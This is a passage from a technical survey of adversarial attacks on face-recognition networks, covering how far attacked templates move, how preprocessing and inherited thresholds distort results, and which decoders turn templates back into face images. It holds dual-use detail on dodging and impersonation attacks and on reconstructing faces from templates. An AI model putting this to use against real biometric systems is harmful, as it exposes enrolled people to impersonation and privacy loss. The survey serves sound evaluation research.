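Suppose Ana's attacked template has a cosine of 0.50 with her clean template and 0.45 with the target's, and that those two are at right angles. The squares of its components must add up to 1. Ana's direction accounts for 0.25 and the target's for 0.20, which leaves 0.55. By squared length, more than half of the template lies in directions that neither photograph's template has. If the clean and target templates have a cosine $c$ with each other, and the attacked template has cosines $a$ and $b$ with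 them, the share that the two directions explain is

$$\frac{a^2+b^2-2abc}{1-c^2}$$

A large remainder can be normal. For example, an unaltered second photograph of Ana with a cosine of 0.50 to the first would have a remainder of about 0.75.

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) attacked ten photographs each of 300 people. They used an ArcFace network to compare a clean photograph with its own attacked version and with the attacked versions of the person's nine other photographs. In one setting the attack almost completely failed, and the cosine was 0.99 for the same photograph and 0.47 for the other nine. Since the noise had barely moved the templates, 0.47 is probably close to the cosine between two ordinary photographs of one person, for that network and those crops.

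An attack that lowers the cosine to the clean template from 1 to 0.47 may move the template no further than a new photograph of the same person would, though perhaps in a quite different direction. The typical cosine between two photographs of the same person depends on the network and the photographs. For the ArcFace network in the first section, the average angle between a photograph and its person's centre was 28.1 degrees. If two photographs at that angle deviate from the centre in unrelated directions, the cosine between them is about 0.78. Each study therefore needs its own baseline, with both the average and the standard deviation.

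The length of the template is harder to interpret. Verification ignores it, but it varies with the picture. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) explains that a training method called MagFace is designed to give longer vectors to better photographs. *FunFace* (2026) studied a network trained with another method, AdaFace, and compared its vector lengths with three automatic estimates of how useful a photograph is for recognition. Length rose with usefulness among poor photographs but fell among good ones. *Learning to Attract and Repel* (2026) reports that blur, covered faces and lighting also affect the length. A shorter vector after an attack may therefore only mean that the noise resembles an ordinary loss of image quality. Comparing it with the vectors from a copy with random noise of the same strength and from a slightly blurred copy would help to check this.

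Yang and colleagues instead looked for the smallest noise that moved each pair of photographs across the threshold, using a coarse search followed by ten rounds of narrowing, and reported the median for each network. This median still distinguishes between networks when every attack at a fixed noise budget succeeds, but any error in the threshold affects it.

### Following the movement through the layers

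The final template shows where the photograph ended up, and the outputs of earlier layers show how it got there. Raw distances at different layers are not comparable, because layers differ in size and scale. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by using ratios. Let $\bar d$ be the average distance between two groups of pictures at some layer, with $Y$ the pictures of the original class, $T$ those of the target class and $x^*$ the attacked picture:

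$$r_1=\frac{\bar d(x^*,Y)}{\bar d(Y,Y)}\qquad r_2=\frac{\bar d(x^*,T)}{\bar d(Y,T)}$$

For an ordinary picture of the original class, both ratios average 1. Dong and colleagues used a label attack to make 500,000 attacked pictures of objects, then measured them at the last convolutional layer. On a ResNet-18, $r_1$ averaged 1.34 and $r_2$ averaged 0.76, so on average the pictures had moved away from their own class and closer to the target class. The paper gives no value of $r_2$ for real members of the target class, so it is unclear how close they came. For faces, two people take the place of the two classes.

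Massoli, Carrara and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, did the most detailed tracking on a face network. They used an SE-ResNet-50 and the test set of VGGFace2, which has about 340 photographs of each of 500 people. At the end of each of the network's 16 blocks of layers, they averaged the output over the image to get one vector, then measured its distance from a representative vector for each person. Each photograph was thus represented by a sequence of 16 sets of 500 distances, or 8,000 in all.

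They then trained small networks to tell the paths of attacked photographs from those of clean ones. The best was an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step. It used cosine distances and represented each person by a real photograph. They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the detector ranks a random attacked photograph above a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

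| Label attack | AUC, attack aimed at a chosen person | AUC, attack aimed at any wrong person |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 0.986 | 0.929 |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 0.991 | 0.930 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.904 | 0.599 |

The figure for Carlini-Wagner is low, as expected for an attack that stops as soon as the label flips. The high figures for the two iterative attacks call for some caution, because they don't separate results by noise budget. The budgets ranged from 0.03 to 0.3 of the pixel range, and the largest, about 76/255, is very heavy noise.

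Massoli and colleagues also tested the detectors on feature attacks, which the detectors had not seen in training. The best AUC was between 0.976 and 0.980 when the noise was meant to make a face match a chosen person. When a match to any wrong person was enough, the four detectors scored between 0.467 and 0.700. Some were no better than guessing, which casts doubt on the team's suggestion that a universal detector might be possible.

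In the same study, Massoli and colleagues checked the final templates against a verification threshold of 0.448, where false accepts and false rejects are equally common. With each pixel change limited to 5, feature attacks aimed at a chosen person raised the share of matches with that person from 4.0% to 92.8%. The share of photographs that failed to match their owner rose only from 5.4% to 18.9%, so most of these templates must have matched both people. The Carlini-Wagner result in the same table looks unreliable. The share of pairs of different people that matched fell from 50.5% before the attack to 34.9% after it, and a baseline of 50.5% is implausible at that threshold. Massoli and colleagues themselves called the attack's behaviour unpredictable.

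Findings differ somewhat on which layers matter. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) found that the deepest layers best separate attacked pictures from clean ones. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) located the weakness in the early layers, because retraining those layers was necessary and sufficient to make a network robust.

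These findings need not conflict, since a disturbance can enter in the early layers and grow until it is easiest to see in the last ones. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) reports results consistent with this. The features of attacked images drifted gradually through the layers from the right class to the wrong one, so a vote among selected middle layers could often recover the right label.

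To detect attacks on face recognition, *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) looked for abnormal responses in the hidden layers of OpenFace and VGG-Face. A later method for general images, *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), reconstructs the outputs of inner layers from the final one and looks for large errors concentrated in a few layers. The simplest version for studying a template needs no detector. At each layer, the investigator divides the distance between the attacked and clean photographs by the usual distance between two photographs of the same person, and notes where the ratio starts to climb.

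### Detection, cropping and resampling

All these figures depend on the pixels that reach the network. Even for clean photographs, *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (2026) reports 81.68% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild with an older set of ArcFace templates and 98.80% with templates regenerated from aligned crops.

Croft and colleagues measured how the choice of face detector affects an attack. They tested three attacks with seven detectors, varying only the preprocessing. The ArcFace network stayed fixed, and the attacker had full access to it. When the attack and the test both used MTCNN crops, one attack lowered the cosine similarity between the templates of the clean and attacked photographs to −0.58. When the test used Dlib crops instead, the similarity for the same files was 0.56. At a FAR of 5%, changing the detector reduced the share of photographs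 that escaped a match by up to 78 percentage points.

The method of shrinking the photograph mattered much less, except in the failed run mentioned above, a momentum attack that used nearest-neighbour resizing. That run left the cosine at 0.87 even in its own setting, and the paper doesn't discuss why.

In these comparisons the team located the face once, on the clean photograph. A real system would locate it on the attacked photograph, where the noise also affects the detector. When Croft and colleagues ran MTCNN again on the attacked photographs, the new face box overlapped the old one by 93 to 94%. That small shift reduced the measured displacement, raising the cosine from −0.58 to −0.30 for one attack and from −0.16 to 0.00 for another.

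The strength of the noise in this study is uncertain. The stated budgets are 8 and 12, presumably out of 255, which would keep the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of pixel differences, above 26 decibels. But the paper reports an average of about 12.5 decibels, which would mean much heavier noise. The comparisons between detectors may well still hold, but the absolute cosines are not safe to reuse.

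Parlayıcı and colleagues studied alignment, the step that Croft and colleagues left out. The standard attack, an iterative one with momentum, lost 56% of its measured protection when the same files went through an aligned crop, which is the drop from 54.8% to 24.4% in the first section. The team's own attack, which decides how much of the noise budget to use on each pixel, lost only 7%, going from 92.9% to 86.0%. The standard attack's loss fell to 36% when the team rebuilt the noise with each network's own published input scaling.

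To find the cause, they added the parts of the aligned pipeline one at a time, using 300 photographs. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of photographs that did not match.

| Added step | Standard attack | Budget-allocating attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping | −4.7 | −0.4 |
| Resampling to the aligned grid | −26.6 | −9.5 |
| Rotation | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| Landmarks shifted by the noise | +1.8 | +3.8 |
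| Total | −30.9 | −6.6 |

Most of the loss comes from resampling. Shrinking the whole photograph maps 256 pixels onto 112, while the aligned crop maps a region of about 199 pixels onto 112. This makes the face 1.28 times larger in the aligned crop, so the network samples the noise at positions the attack did not account for.

In a further test, the team moved the sampling grid by half an output pixel and kept the scale and crop the same. On IR152, the share of photographs that escaped through the standard attack fell from 66.0% to 10.5%. The budget-allocating attack lost at most 3.5 percentage points on any network. Most of the standard attack's noise is fine grain, which depends on exactly where the samples fall, while most of the budget-allocating attack's noise is coarser.

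The half-pixel shift is a useful check when measuring templates, because a displacement that disappears under it is specific to one resizing of the photograph. The table seems to contradict Croft and colleagues, since here the shift in the landmarks helped the attack. Parlayıcı and colleagues attribute the difference to where each attack was optimised, because a shifted crop spoils noise fitted to the original crop but not noise fitted to the whole photograph.

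Resizing the original photograph with the wrong filter can also spoil the clean reference. Parlayıcı and colleagues had stored some attacked photographs at 256 by 256 pixels and had to shrink the originals again to compare them. The largest pixel difference was 16/255 with the right filter, exactly the perturbation budget, but 53/255 with another common filter. Subtracting one file from the other and checking the largest difference quickly catches this error.

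### A shift that needs no threshold

If almost no photographs escape a match under either kind of preprocessing, or almost all do, the difference between the percentages that escape is near zero, whatever happened to the templates. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore compared cosines directly and derived the measure from the distance to the threshold.

For preprocessing $P$ with threshold $\tau_P$, let $\cos_P$ be the cosine between the attacked photograph and its clean version, both prepared with $P$. The margin by which the photograph escapes is

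$$m_P=\tau_P-\cos_P$$

Going from the whole photograph to the aligned crop changes the margin by

$$\Delta m=(\tau_{\text{aligned}}-\tau_{\text{whole}})-(\cos_{\text{aligned}}-\cos_{\text{whole}})$$

An unaltered photograph has a cosine of 1 with itself in both cases, so its margin changes by $\tau_{\text{aligned}}-\tau_{\text{whole}}$. That part has nothing to do with the noise. Subtracting it leaves

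$$\Delta\cos=\cos_{\text{whole}}-\cos_{\text{aligned}}$$

and both thresholds have cancelled. A negative value means that the attacked photograph stays closer to its clean version after alignment, so the whole-photograph test exaggerated the movement. As the team acknowledges, subtracting two cosines is nothing new. The derivation shows that the result does not depend on anyone's choice of threshold.

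The two measures behave very differently as the budget grows. These figures are for the standard attack on 300 photographs.

| Budget (out of 255) | Change in escaped matches, points | Δcos |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −2.7 | −0.030 |
| 12 | −11.0 | −0.037 |
| 16 | −22.2 | −0.037 |
| 21 | −20.1 | −0.034 |
| 26 | −10.7 | −0.032 |
| 32 | −5.2 | −0.028 |

The change in percentages varies by a factor of 8.2, while the cosine shift varies by a factor of 1.34. From the percentages alone, alignment would seem to matter a lot at 16/255 and hardly at all at 8/255 or 32/255.

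In the main run of 1,000 photographs, the average shift was −0.109 for the standard attack and −0.013 for the budget-allocating one. On three newer networks that were not used to build the noise, the shifts were −0.239 and −0.142, so the error from skipping alignment was larger on current networks than on the older ones that most studies use. The whole-photograph test can also understate an attack's effect, as it did for TIP-IM, which had a shift of +0.184 at a budget of 16/255. TIP-IM was the only one of thirteen published methods in the team's survey that aligned faces in its evaluation.

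The cosine shift doesn't show whether a photograph would match, and the same shift can mean more on one network than on another. In five of six comparisons, MobileFace's shift had the opposite sign to those of the other three older networks. On whole photographs, MobileFace gives different people unusually similar templates, which leaves an attack less room to lower the cosine. Correcting for this removed about half of the anomaly.

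### Thresholds carried over from other studies

A study needs a threshold to decide whether a photograph matches. Ten of the thirteen methods in the survey by Parlayıcı and colleagues used the same four thresholds, one for each network. These are supposed to give a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 1%, but no paper explained where they came from. The earliest copy the team could date was in code from July 2021. The team tested the thresholds on 500 clean photographs of different people.

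| Network | Inherited threshold | FAR on aligned crops | FAR on whole photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 1.41% | 2.32% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 1.82% | 3.67% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 2.04% | 2.38% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.79% | 5.36% |

The match thresholds are roughly right for aligned crops, but many of these studies applied them to whole photographs, where they accept between 2.3% and 5.4% of strangers as matches.

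A threshold that is too low makes dodging look harder than it is, because fewer attacked photographs fall below it, and makes impersonation look easier, because more rise above it. Parlayıcı and colleagues reran AMT-GAN and DiffAM, two published impersonation methods that add make-up. With thresholds that matched the preprocessing, AMT-GAN's success rate on whole photographs fell from 30.2% to 14.1% and DiffAM's from 31.6% to 14.7%, even though the templates had moved the same way.

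Cropping to the detector's box without aligning the face was worse still. On three newer networks, thresholds that gave a FAR of 1% on aligned crops gave between 2.56% and 8.86% on unaligned ones. Thresholds also often fail to carry over from one dataset to another, according to *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition* (2026). *On the Capacity of Distinguishable Synthetic Identity Generation under Face Verification* (2026) says that a threshold that meets the intended FAR on Labeled Faces in the Wild may not meet it on DigiFace, a set of computer-generated faces.

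The number of stored photographs affects the threshold too. If a system accepts a face that matches any one of several stored photographs, a stranger has several chances to pass. To keep the FAR at 1% for IR152 on whole photographs, Parlayıcı and colleagues had to raise the threshold from 0.228 with one stored photograph to 0.296 with four and 0.322 with nine. An attacked template with a similarity of 0.25 to the target would therefore match with one stored photograph but not with four or nine.

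## Choosing a decoder that turns templates into images

Cosine similarity measures how far an attacked template has moved, but the investigator needs a decoder to see what that change looks like in a face. A template leaves most of the photograph undetermined, so every decoder has to fill in the missing details. The four main families of decoders differ mainly in what they use to do this.

### Searching over pixels

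The oldest family needs no trained decoder. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, adjust the pixels of an image by gradient descent until the network's output for it is close to a given vector $t$. They minimise

$$R(x)+C\,\frac{\|f(x)-t\|^2}{\|t\|^2}$$

where $R$ penalises images that look unnatural, for example because neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and $C$ sets the balance between the two terms.

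The second term is the objective of a feature attack, up to a constant, with no limit on the pixel changes. Without $R$, the search could return meaningless grain with the right template. The method's only assumption about the image is that it should be smooth. It uses no example faces, so its results can look strange, but it also cannot draw on such examples to make up a plausible face. Different runs can give different images for the same vector, which helps show what the vector leaves undetermined. Mahendran and Vedaldi show four reconstructions from a single 1,000-number output of a network for general images.

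They also ask how a network's early layers can be largely invertible when tiny noise can change its output so much. They suggest that such noise is very unlikely to occur in natural images. This is a problem when decoding an attacked template, because the image that produced it was the source's face plus noise, and $R$ penalises the noise. The search may instead settle on a smooth picture of somebody else.

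### Regression networks

A regression decoder is a network that learns from pairs of templates and photographs to output the photograph. After training, it needs only one pass per template. But many photographs share nearly the same template, and Mahendran and Vedaldi warn that a learned inverse may return an "average pre-image". With a squared pixel loss, this follows from the arithmetic, because the output with the smallest expected error is the average of all the photographs that fit the template:

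$$\hat x(t)=\mathbb{E}[x\mid t]$$

Suppose a certain background pixel has the value 40 in half of the training photographs with templates like Ana's and 200 in the other half. If the decoder outputs 200, it is right half the time and wrong by 160 the other half, for a mean squared error of 12,800. If it outputs 120, it is always wrong by 80, and the mean squared error is 6,400. Training therefore favours 120, a grey that appears in none of the photographs. The same averaging blurs a hairline or head position that the template does not determine, while features that it does determine come out sharp. Blur is thus a rough guide to what the template does not determine, although a decoder that is too small or poorly trained also produces it.

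Mai, Cao and colleagues introduced NbNet, the best-known early decoder of this kind, in *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (2017). NbNet enlarges a FaceNet template step by step into a 160-by-160 image. They trained versions with a pixel loss and versions with a perceptual loss, which compares the decoded and original images using the inner layers of another network. They evaluated the decoded images with two now-standard tests. A Type-I test compares the decoded image with the photograph that produced the template, and a Type-II test compares it with a different photograph of the same person. On Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), at a FAR of one in a thousand, 95.20% of images passed the Type-I test and 58.05% passed the Type-II test.

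Regression has improved a lot since then. *LBFTI* (Shen, Gan and Xia, 2026) uses separate small networks to draw the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and skin. A larger network then merges these layers, adds the background and receives the template a second time. With ArcFace templates, the decoder passed the Type-II test on LFW in 95.1% of cases, compared with 63% to 70% for three decoders built on a pretrained face generator. On AgeDB, where photographs of one person can be decades apart, it passed in 33.0% of cases, which was low but higher than the other three. Without the second copy of the template, the LFW rate fell to 14.4%, so the small networks had apparently lost much of the information about identity.

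### Mapping templates into a face generator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce realistic images by competing with a second network that tries to tell them from real ones. StyleGAN3, a GAN widely used to generate faces, first converts random numbers into an intermediate code and then draws a face from that code. In *Face Reconstruction from Facial Templates by Learning Latent Space*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2023) kept the drawing part fixed and trained a small two-layer network to produce the code from a template and random noise. Their loss combined the pixel error with the distance between the templates of the original and decoded images.

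With these two terms alone, the mapping could produce codes from which StyleGAN3 generates something that isn't a face. The team therefore added a critic, a network that compares the new codes with StyleGAN3's usual ones and pushes the mapping towards the usual range. The decoded face is sharp and high-resolution, with skin texture, hair and background based on what the generator learned in its own training. The critic is a serious drawback for a study of perturbations, because the investigator wants to see when an attacked template is unlike any ordinary photograph's, but the critic has trained the mapping to produce ordinary faces.

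In *CLIP-FTI*, Dai, Shen and colleagues tried to recover finer details by adding descriptions of the eyes, nose and mouth. At decoding time, a small network predicts these descriptions from the template alone, so they add no information about the person beyond what the template contains, but they help the generator use that information. In one setting on LFW, the Type-II rate at a FAR of one in a thousand was 81.7%, compared with 46.6% for Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's decoder. Similarity to the original photograph was almost the same, at 0.253 compared with 0.243 on MS-SSIM, a measure of structural similarity with a maximum of 1.

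When Dai and colleagues removed the part of the loss that compares facial attributes, all four measures of similarity to the original improved slightly, but the Type-II rate fell from 72.3% to 64.5%. Making images more similar to the original photograph evidently doesn't always make them better at passing verification. The paper gives the full model's rate as 72.3% in one table and 81.7% in another, without explaining the difference.

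### Diffusion models and face foundation models

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image appears. Arc2Face is a diffusion model, fine-tuned on 42 million images, that generates faces from the templates of one particular recognition network. It can't directly use templates from other networks. Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel (2024), in *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model*, solved this with a single linear layer, a 512-by-512 table of weights that converts another network's templates into the kind Arc2Face uses. Training the layer on 10,000 photographs took about six seconds.

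The next table shows the percentage of images decoded from ArcFace templates that matched the enrolled person at a FAR of one in a thousand. MOBIO is a set of photographs taken with mobile devices.

| Decoder | MOBIO | LFW | AgeDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| NbNet, best version | 49.1 | 61.7 | 13.2 |
| StyleGAN3 mapping (2023) | 81.9 | 77.1 | 48.6 |
| Later convolutional network (2023) | 95.7 | 90.7 | 58.1 |
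| Arc2Face with adapter | 100.0 | 95.7 | 86.4 |

The team also tested the decoded LFW images on five networks that had not been used to produce the templates. The match rates ranged from 52.5% on RepVGG to 92.4% on ElasticFace. The decoded faces passed as the right person nearly as often as real photographs did. RepVGG recognises only 58.1% of genuine pairs of LFW photographs at that FAR, and on AttentionNet the decoded images matched in 73.4% of cases and genuine pairs in 72.8%.

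The decoded images reproduced the content of the photograph less well. The team reports failures on age, extreme poses and expressions, and sometimes ethnicity. Some images also had visible artefacts, which the team thinks may appear when the adapter's output falls outside the range of templates Arc2Face was trained on. The adapter was trained only on ordinary photographs, so an attacked template could well cause the same problem.

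Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, translate templates for IPA-FaceID, another diffusion decoder, which takes both a template and a text prompt. They always used the prompt "front portrait of a person", so a frontal pose in the output is not evidence of the pose in the template. For IRSE50 templates of high-resolution celebrity photographs, an average of 83.7% of their images matched across four other networks at a FAR of 1%. The 2023 StyleGAN3 mapping reached 72.7%, and MAP2V, which searches StyleGAN codes separately for each template, reached 77.9%. On 500 low-resolution LFW photographs, however, MAP2V did slightly better, with 65.0% against their 63.3%.

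*DiffMI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines diffusion with search. It keeps a pool of 1,000 noise patterns that produce clear faces, picks the three whose faces best match the template, and adjusts these patterns with a gradient attack. The search stops once the cosine similarity reaches a preset level, 0.98 or 0.99 depending on the network.

Their comparison is the most useful one here because it covers regression, GANs and diffusion with several measures of image quality. LPIPS compares each decoded image with the original photograph using a network's inner layers, and SSIM measures the structural similarity between the two. FID compares the decoded images as a group with a group of real photographs. NIQE measures unnatural distortions without using the original. The Type-II rates are averages over four recognition networks, including the one that produced the templates.

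| Decoder | Type-II rate, % | LPIPS (lower is closer) | SSIM (higher is closer) | FID (lower is more realistic) | NIQE (lower is more natural) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSCasConv, regression | 95.0 | 0.492 | 0.556 | 89.6 | 12.4 |
| StyleGAN mapping | 59.7 | 0.563 | 0.393 | 70.7 | 8.3 |
| MAP2V, StyleGAN search | 79.2 | 0.565 | 0.443 | 89.1 | 6.9 |
| DiffMI, diffusion search | 94.7 | 0.642 | 0.331 | 57.5 | 7.2 |

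The regression network and the diffusion search are almost tied on recognition. The regression images are the closest to the original photographs but have the worst scores for realism. The diffusion images are the most realistic by FID and the furthest from the originals. MAP2V has a better NIQE score for naturalness than DiffMI, although Wang and colleagues credit DiffMI with the best.

### Why an image that passes verification can mislead

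A decoded face can pass verification even when its template is far from the original. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel show six decoded faces whose templates have cosines between 0.60 and 0.82 with the originals, or angles of 35 to 53 degrees. All six would pass the ArcFace thresholds quoted earlier. An impersonation attack may need to turn the template by only 18 degrees, so the decoder's error can be two or three times as large as the movement under study. A good match rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the movement will be visible.

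A realistic generator also produces a complete face from an incomplete template, so a viewer who sees only a clean portrait cannot tell how much of it came from the template. When Han and colleagues replaced half of each template's values with zeros, the StyleGAN3 mapping began to give different people similar, standardised faces. With less than 30% of the values left, the team's own decoder still produced images that matched in 32.5% of cases, though with noticeable artefacts.

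Search methods can also fail by producing adversarial images of their own. When Wang and colleagues ran a plain gradient attack through the diffusion model, the resulting images matched other photographs of the right person 99.6% of the time on ArcFace, the network that guided the search, but only 61.3% of the time on FaceNet. DiffMI's more careful search raised the FaceNet figure to 91.0%. A high cosine similarity on the network that guided the search is therefore weak evidence that the image shows the right face.

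People can help catch such errors. Ten participants in Wang and colleagues' study judged 71.5% of a set of decoded LFW faces to show the same person as the original. When choosing among three candidates, they picked the right person 80.5% of the time. These results support the claim that the images preserve identity, but participants weren't asked whether the expression, age or lighting was right.

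### How the Deep Face Decoder works

Križaj and colleagues trained the Deep Face Decoder on VGGFace2, a set of about 3.31 million photographs, as follows.

1. The software crops the aligned face and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels.
2. A fixed recognition network computes the template. VGG-16 gives 4,096 numbers, from the last layer before its classifier, and ResNet-50 gives 2,048, from its final averaging layer.
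3. The decoder, an inverted VGG network, turns the template into an image. An ordinary VGG network shrinks an image in stages while extracting features, and the inverted one expands features in stages into an image.
4. The training software compares the decoded image $\hat x$ with the original $x$ and adjusts only the decoder. Training runs for up to ten passes through the data and stops early after three passes without improvement on held-out photographs.

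The comparison uses three losses:

$$L_{\text{pix}}=\|x-\hat x\|^2,\qquad L_{\text{grad}}=\|\nabla x-\nabla\hat x\|^2,\qquad L_{\text{perc}}=\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(\hat x)\|^2$$

The pixel loss compares colours and brightness. The gradient loss compares the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises missing edges. But it is also a squared error, so it still favours an average when the template doesn't determine where an edge should be. The perceptual loss compares features $\varphi$ from an inner layer of a face-recognition network, and tolerates small shifts that would produce a large pixel loss.

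The decoder computes all three loss terms over the whole image and again over the central face region, then adds the six terms with equal weight. The central-region terms make errors in the eyes, nose and mouth count for more than errors in the background. Križaj and colleagues left out an adversarial loss because it makes images more realistic but introduces distortions that affect how people interpret them.

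The decoder has four variants, each named first for the network that computes the template and then for the one that supplies the perceptual loss. VGG-VGG and ResNet-ResNet are white-box variants, which use inner layers of the network under study. VGG-ResNet and ResNet-VGG are black-box variants, which need only that network's templates and the matching photographs. White-box and black-box images of the same template looked much alike, so an investigator can train a usable decoder without access to the recognition network's weights.

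### The ablation and the PSNR scores

The team's main score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{mean squared pixel error}}$$

Higher values are better. Križaj and colleagues ran an ablation on the VGG-ResNet variant, removing losses to see what each contributed.

| Losses | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, whole image and face region | 18.76 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
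| All three, whole image only | 18.44 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Pixel and gradient | 18.41 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Pixel and perceptual | 18.67 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Gradient and perceptual | 17.84 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Pixel only | 18.62 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Gradient only | 17.78 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Perceptual only | 14.02 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

The pixel loss alone gives a PSNR within 0.14 decibels of the full set of losses, as expected, because PSNR is calculated from the pixel error. The other losses mainly improve LPIPS. The face-region losses add 0.32 decibels, and the team reports that they make the eyes, nose and mouth visibly better. Hats, hair, pose and covered faces came out much the same whichever losses the team used, so the choice of loss probably doesn't explain why these features appear in the images. However, all the versions shared one architecture and one training set, so the test can't rule out an influence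 from those.

The four variants scored as follows.

| Variant | Access to the network | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-VGG | White-box | 17.71 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| VGG-ResNet | Black-box | 18.44 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| ResNet-VGG | Black-box | 14.98 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| ResNet-ResNet | White-box | 15.28 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

According to the text, these variants use the complete loss, but the VGG-ResNet scores are identical to those in the ablation that uses only whole-image losses. Either the team trained the variants without the face-region losses or one of the entries is wrong. The difference is small compared with the roughly 3-decibel gap between VGG and ResNet templates.

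Križaj and colleagues attribute that gap to the ResNet template, which they think discards more information about pose and background. This is plausible, because if the template doesn't record the head's position or the background, even a perfect regression decoder has to produce an average of the possibilities, which lowers its PSNR. ResNet-50 is also the more accurate recogniser, at 97.3% on LFW compared with 95.3%, and it was more robust when the team shifted and rescaled the faces.

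But the same scores could arise because the decoder works less well on ResNet templates. Both kinds of template were decoded with an inverted VGG design and the same training settings, and this design may suit VGG features better. The ResNet template might contain the pose in a form that the decoder failed to learn. The choice of perceptual network can't explain the gap, because swapping it changes the PSNR by at most 0.73 decibels. Template length probably isn't the cause either, because 512-number templates from VGG-16 produced images that looked about as good as those from the 4,096-number ones.

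Training a small network to predict head pose directly from the ResNet template could separate the two main explanations. If the network succeeds where the decoded images show the wrong pose, the template contains the pose information and the decoder fails to reproduce it. Computing PSNR over the face region alone would also show how much of the gap comes from the background.

Križaj and colleagues took twelve decoded images from two earlier publications, one of them the NbNet paper, and decoded the same photographs with their four variants. Their PSNR was higher in 47 of the 48 comparisons. The exception was a VGG-VGG image that scored 10.58 against NbNet's 16.38. These results are weaker evidence of better quality than they seem. The earlier methods worked from other networks' templates and aimed for a face match rather than pixel similarity, so a lower PSNR was to be expected.

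### Selection criteria for studying perturbations

A regression decoder trained without an adversarial loss is the best starting point. It produces the same image every time for the same template, is less able to invent details, and tends to blur what it can't determine. The Deep Face Decoder is one such decoder, and Križaj and colleagues have already used it on attacked photographs. Newer regression networks such as LBFTI may give better images, but they are also trained to produce images whose templates match the original, so their images need more checking on other recognition networks.

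The decoder must match the exact recognition network under study. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues point out that even two networks trained with the same ArcFace loss produce incompatible templates if their training data and starting weights differ. The cropping and template scaling must also match those used to train the decoder. A decoder trained on unscaled templates may behave unpredictably if it receives templates scaled to length 1.

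Before decoding any attacked template, the investigator should find out how small a change the decoder can show. One way is to take the clean templates $a$ and $b$ of two people, scaled to length 1 and roughly at right angles, and decode the mixtures

$$t(\theta)=a\cos\theta+b\sin\theta$$

for angles from 0 to 90 degrees, restoring the usual length if the decoder expects it. If the images at 0 and 18 degrees look the same, the decoder can't reveal an impersonation that only just crosses a threshold of 0.31. A pass is less conclusive, because real attacks also move templates in directions that no mixture of two clean templates covers.

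The decoded image of an attacked template should be compared with the decoded image of the clean template, not with the original photograph. A PSNR of 18.44 corresponds to a typical error of about 31 brightness levels out of 255, and a PSNR of 14.98 to about 45. Both are several times the maximum change of 8 levels that an attack budget of 8/255 allows, so nearly all of the visible difference between an attacked photograph and its decoded image could come from the decoder. The comparison also needs decoded images of several ordinary photographs of the same person, to show how much the output varies without an attack.

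A diffusion or GAN decoder is still useful as a second check on identity, provided the investigator decodes each clean and attacked pair with the same random noise and repeats this with several noise patterns. Otherwise, a new hairstyle may come from the noise rather than the attack. Speed may limit the number of repeats. Han and colleagues' decoder takes 2.6 seconds per image, while DiffMI takes 98 to 256 seconds, or up to three days for 1,000 templates.

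## Reading the images decoded from attacked templates

Two teams have decoded what a network computes from attacked images, with opposite results. The decoded images looked like the target in the first experiment, which used photographs of objects and animals, but mostly like the source in the second, which used a photograph of a face.

### Feature attacks on pictures of objects

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, ran the first experiment. Earlier research had mostly tried to change class labels. The team found it unsurprising that this was easy, because one label can cover a huge region of a network's inner space, so they set a harder goal. They took a source image $I_s$ and a "guide" image $I_g$, which plays the part of the target, and looked for an image close to the source that gives nearly the same inner output as the guide:

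$$\min_I\ \|\varphi_k(I)-\varphi_k(I_g)\|^2\quad\text{with}\quad \|I-I_s\|_\infty<\delta$$

Here $\varphi_k(I)$ is the output of layer $k$, and the condition limits the change in any pixel value to $\delta$, usually 10 out of 255. This is the feature attack described earlier, with a different optimiser, L-BFGS-B. Most of the tests used Caffenet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The attacks mainly targeted FC7, the layer just below the class scores. Its output, a vector of 4,096 numbers, corresponds to a face template.

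The attack also changed the predicted labels, although its objective doesn't include them. For 100 random pairs, Caffenet never gave the attacked image the source's label, and it gave the guide's label in 95% of cases. For attacks built on five other networks, the guide's label was assigned in 97% to 100% of cases. The noise was fairly specific to the network it was built on. Other networks misclassified 54% of the attacked images on average, usually without assigning the guide's label.

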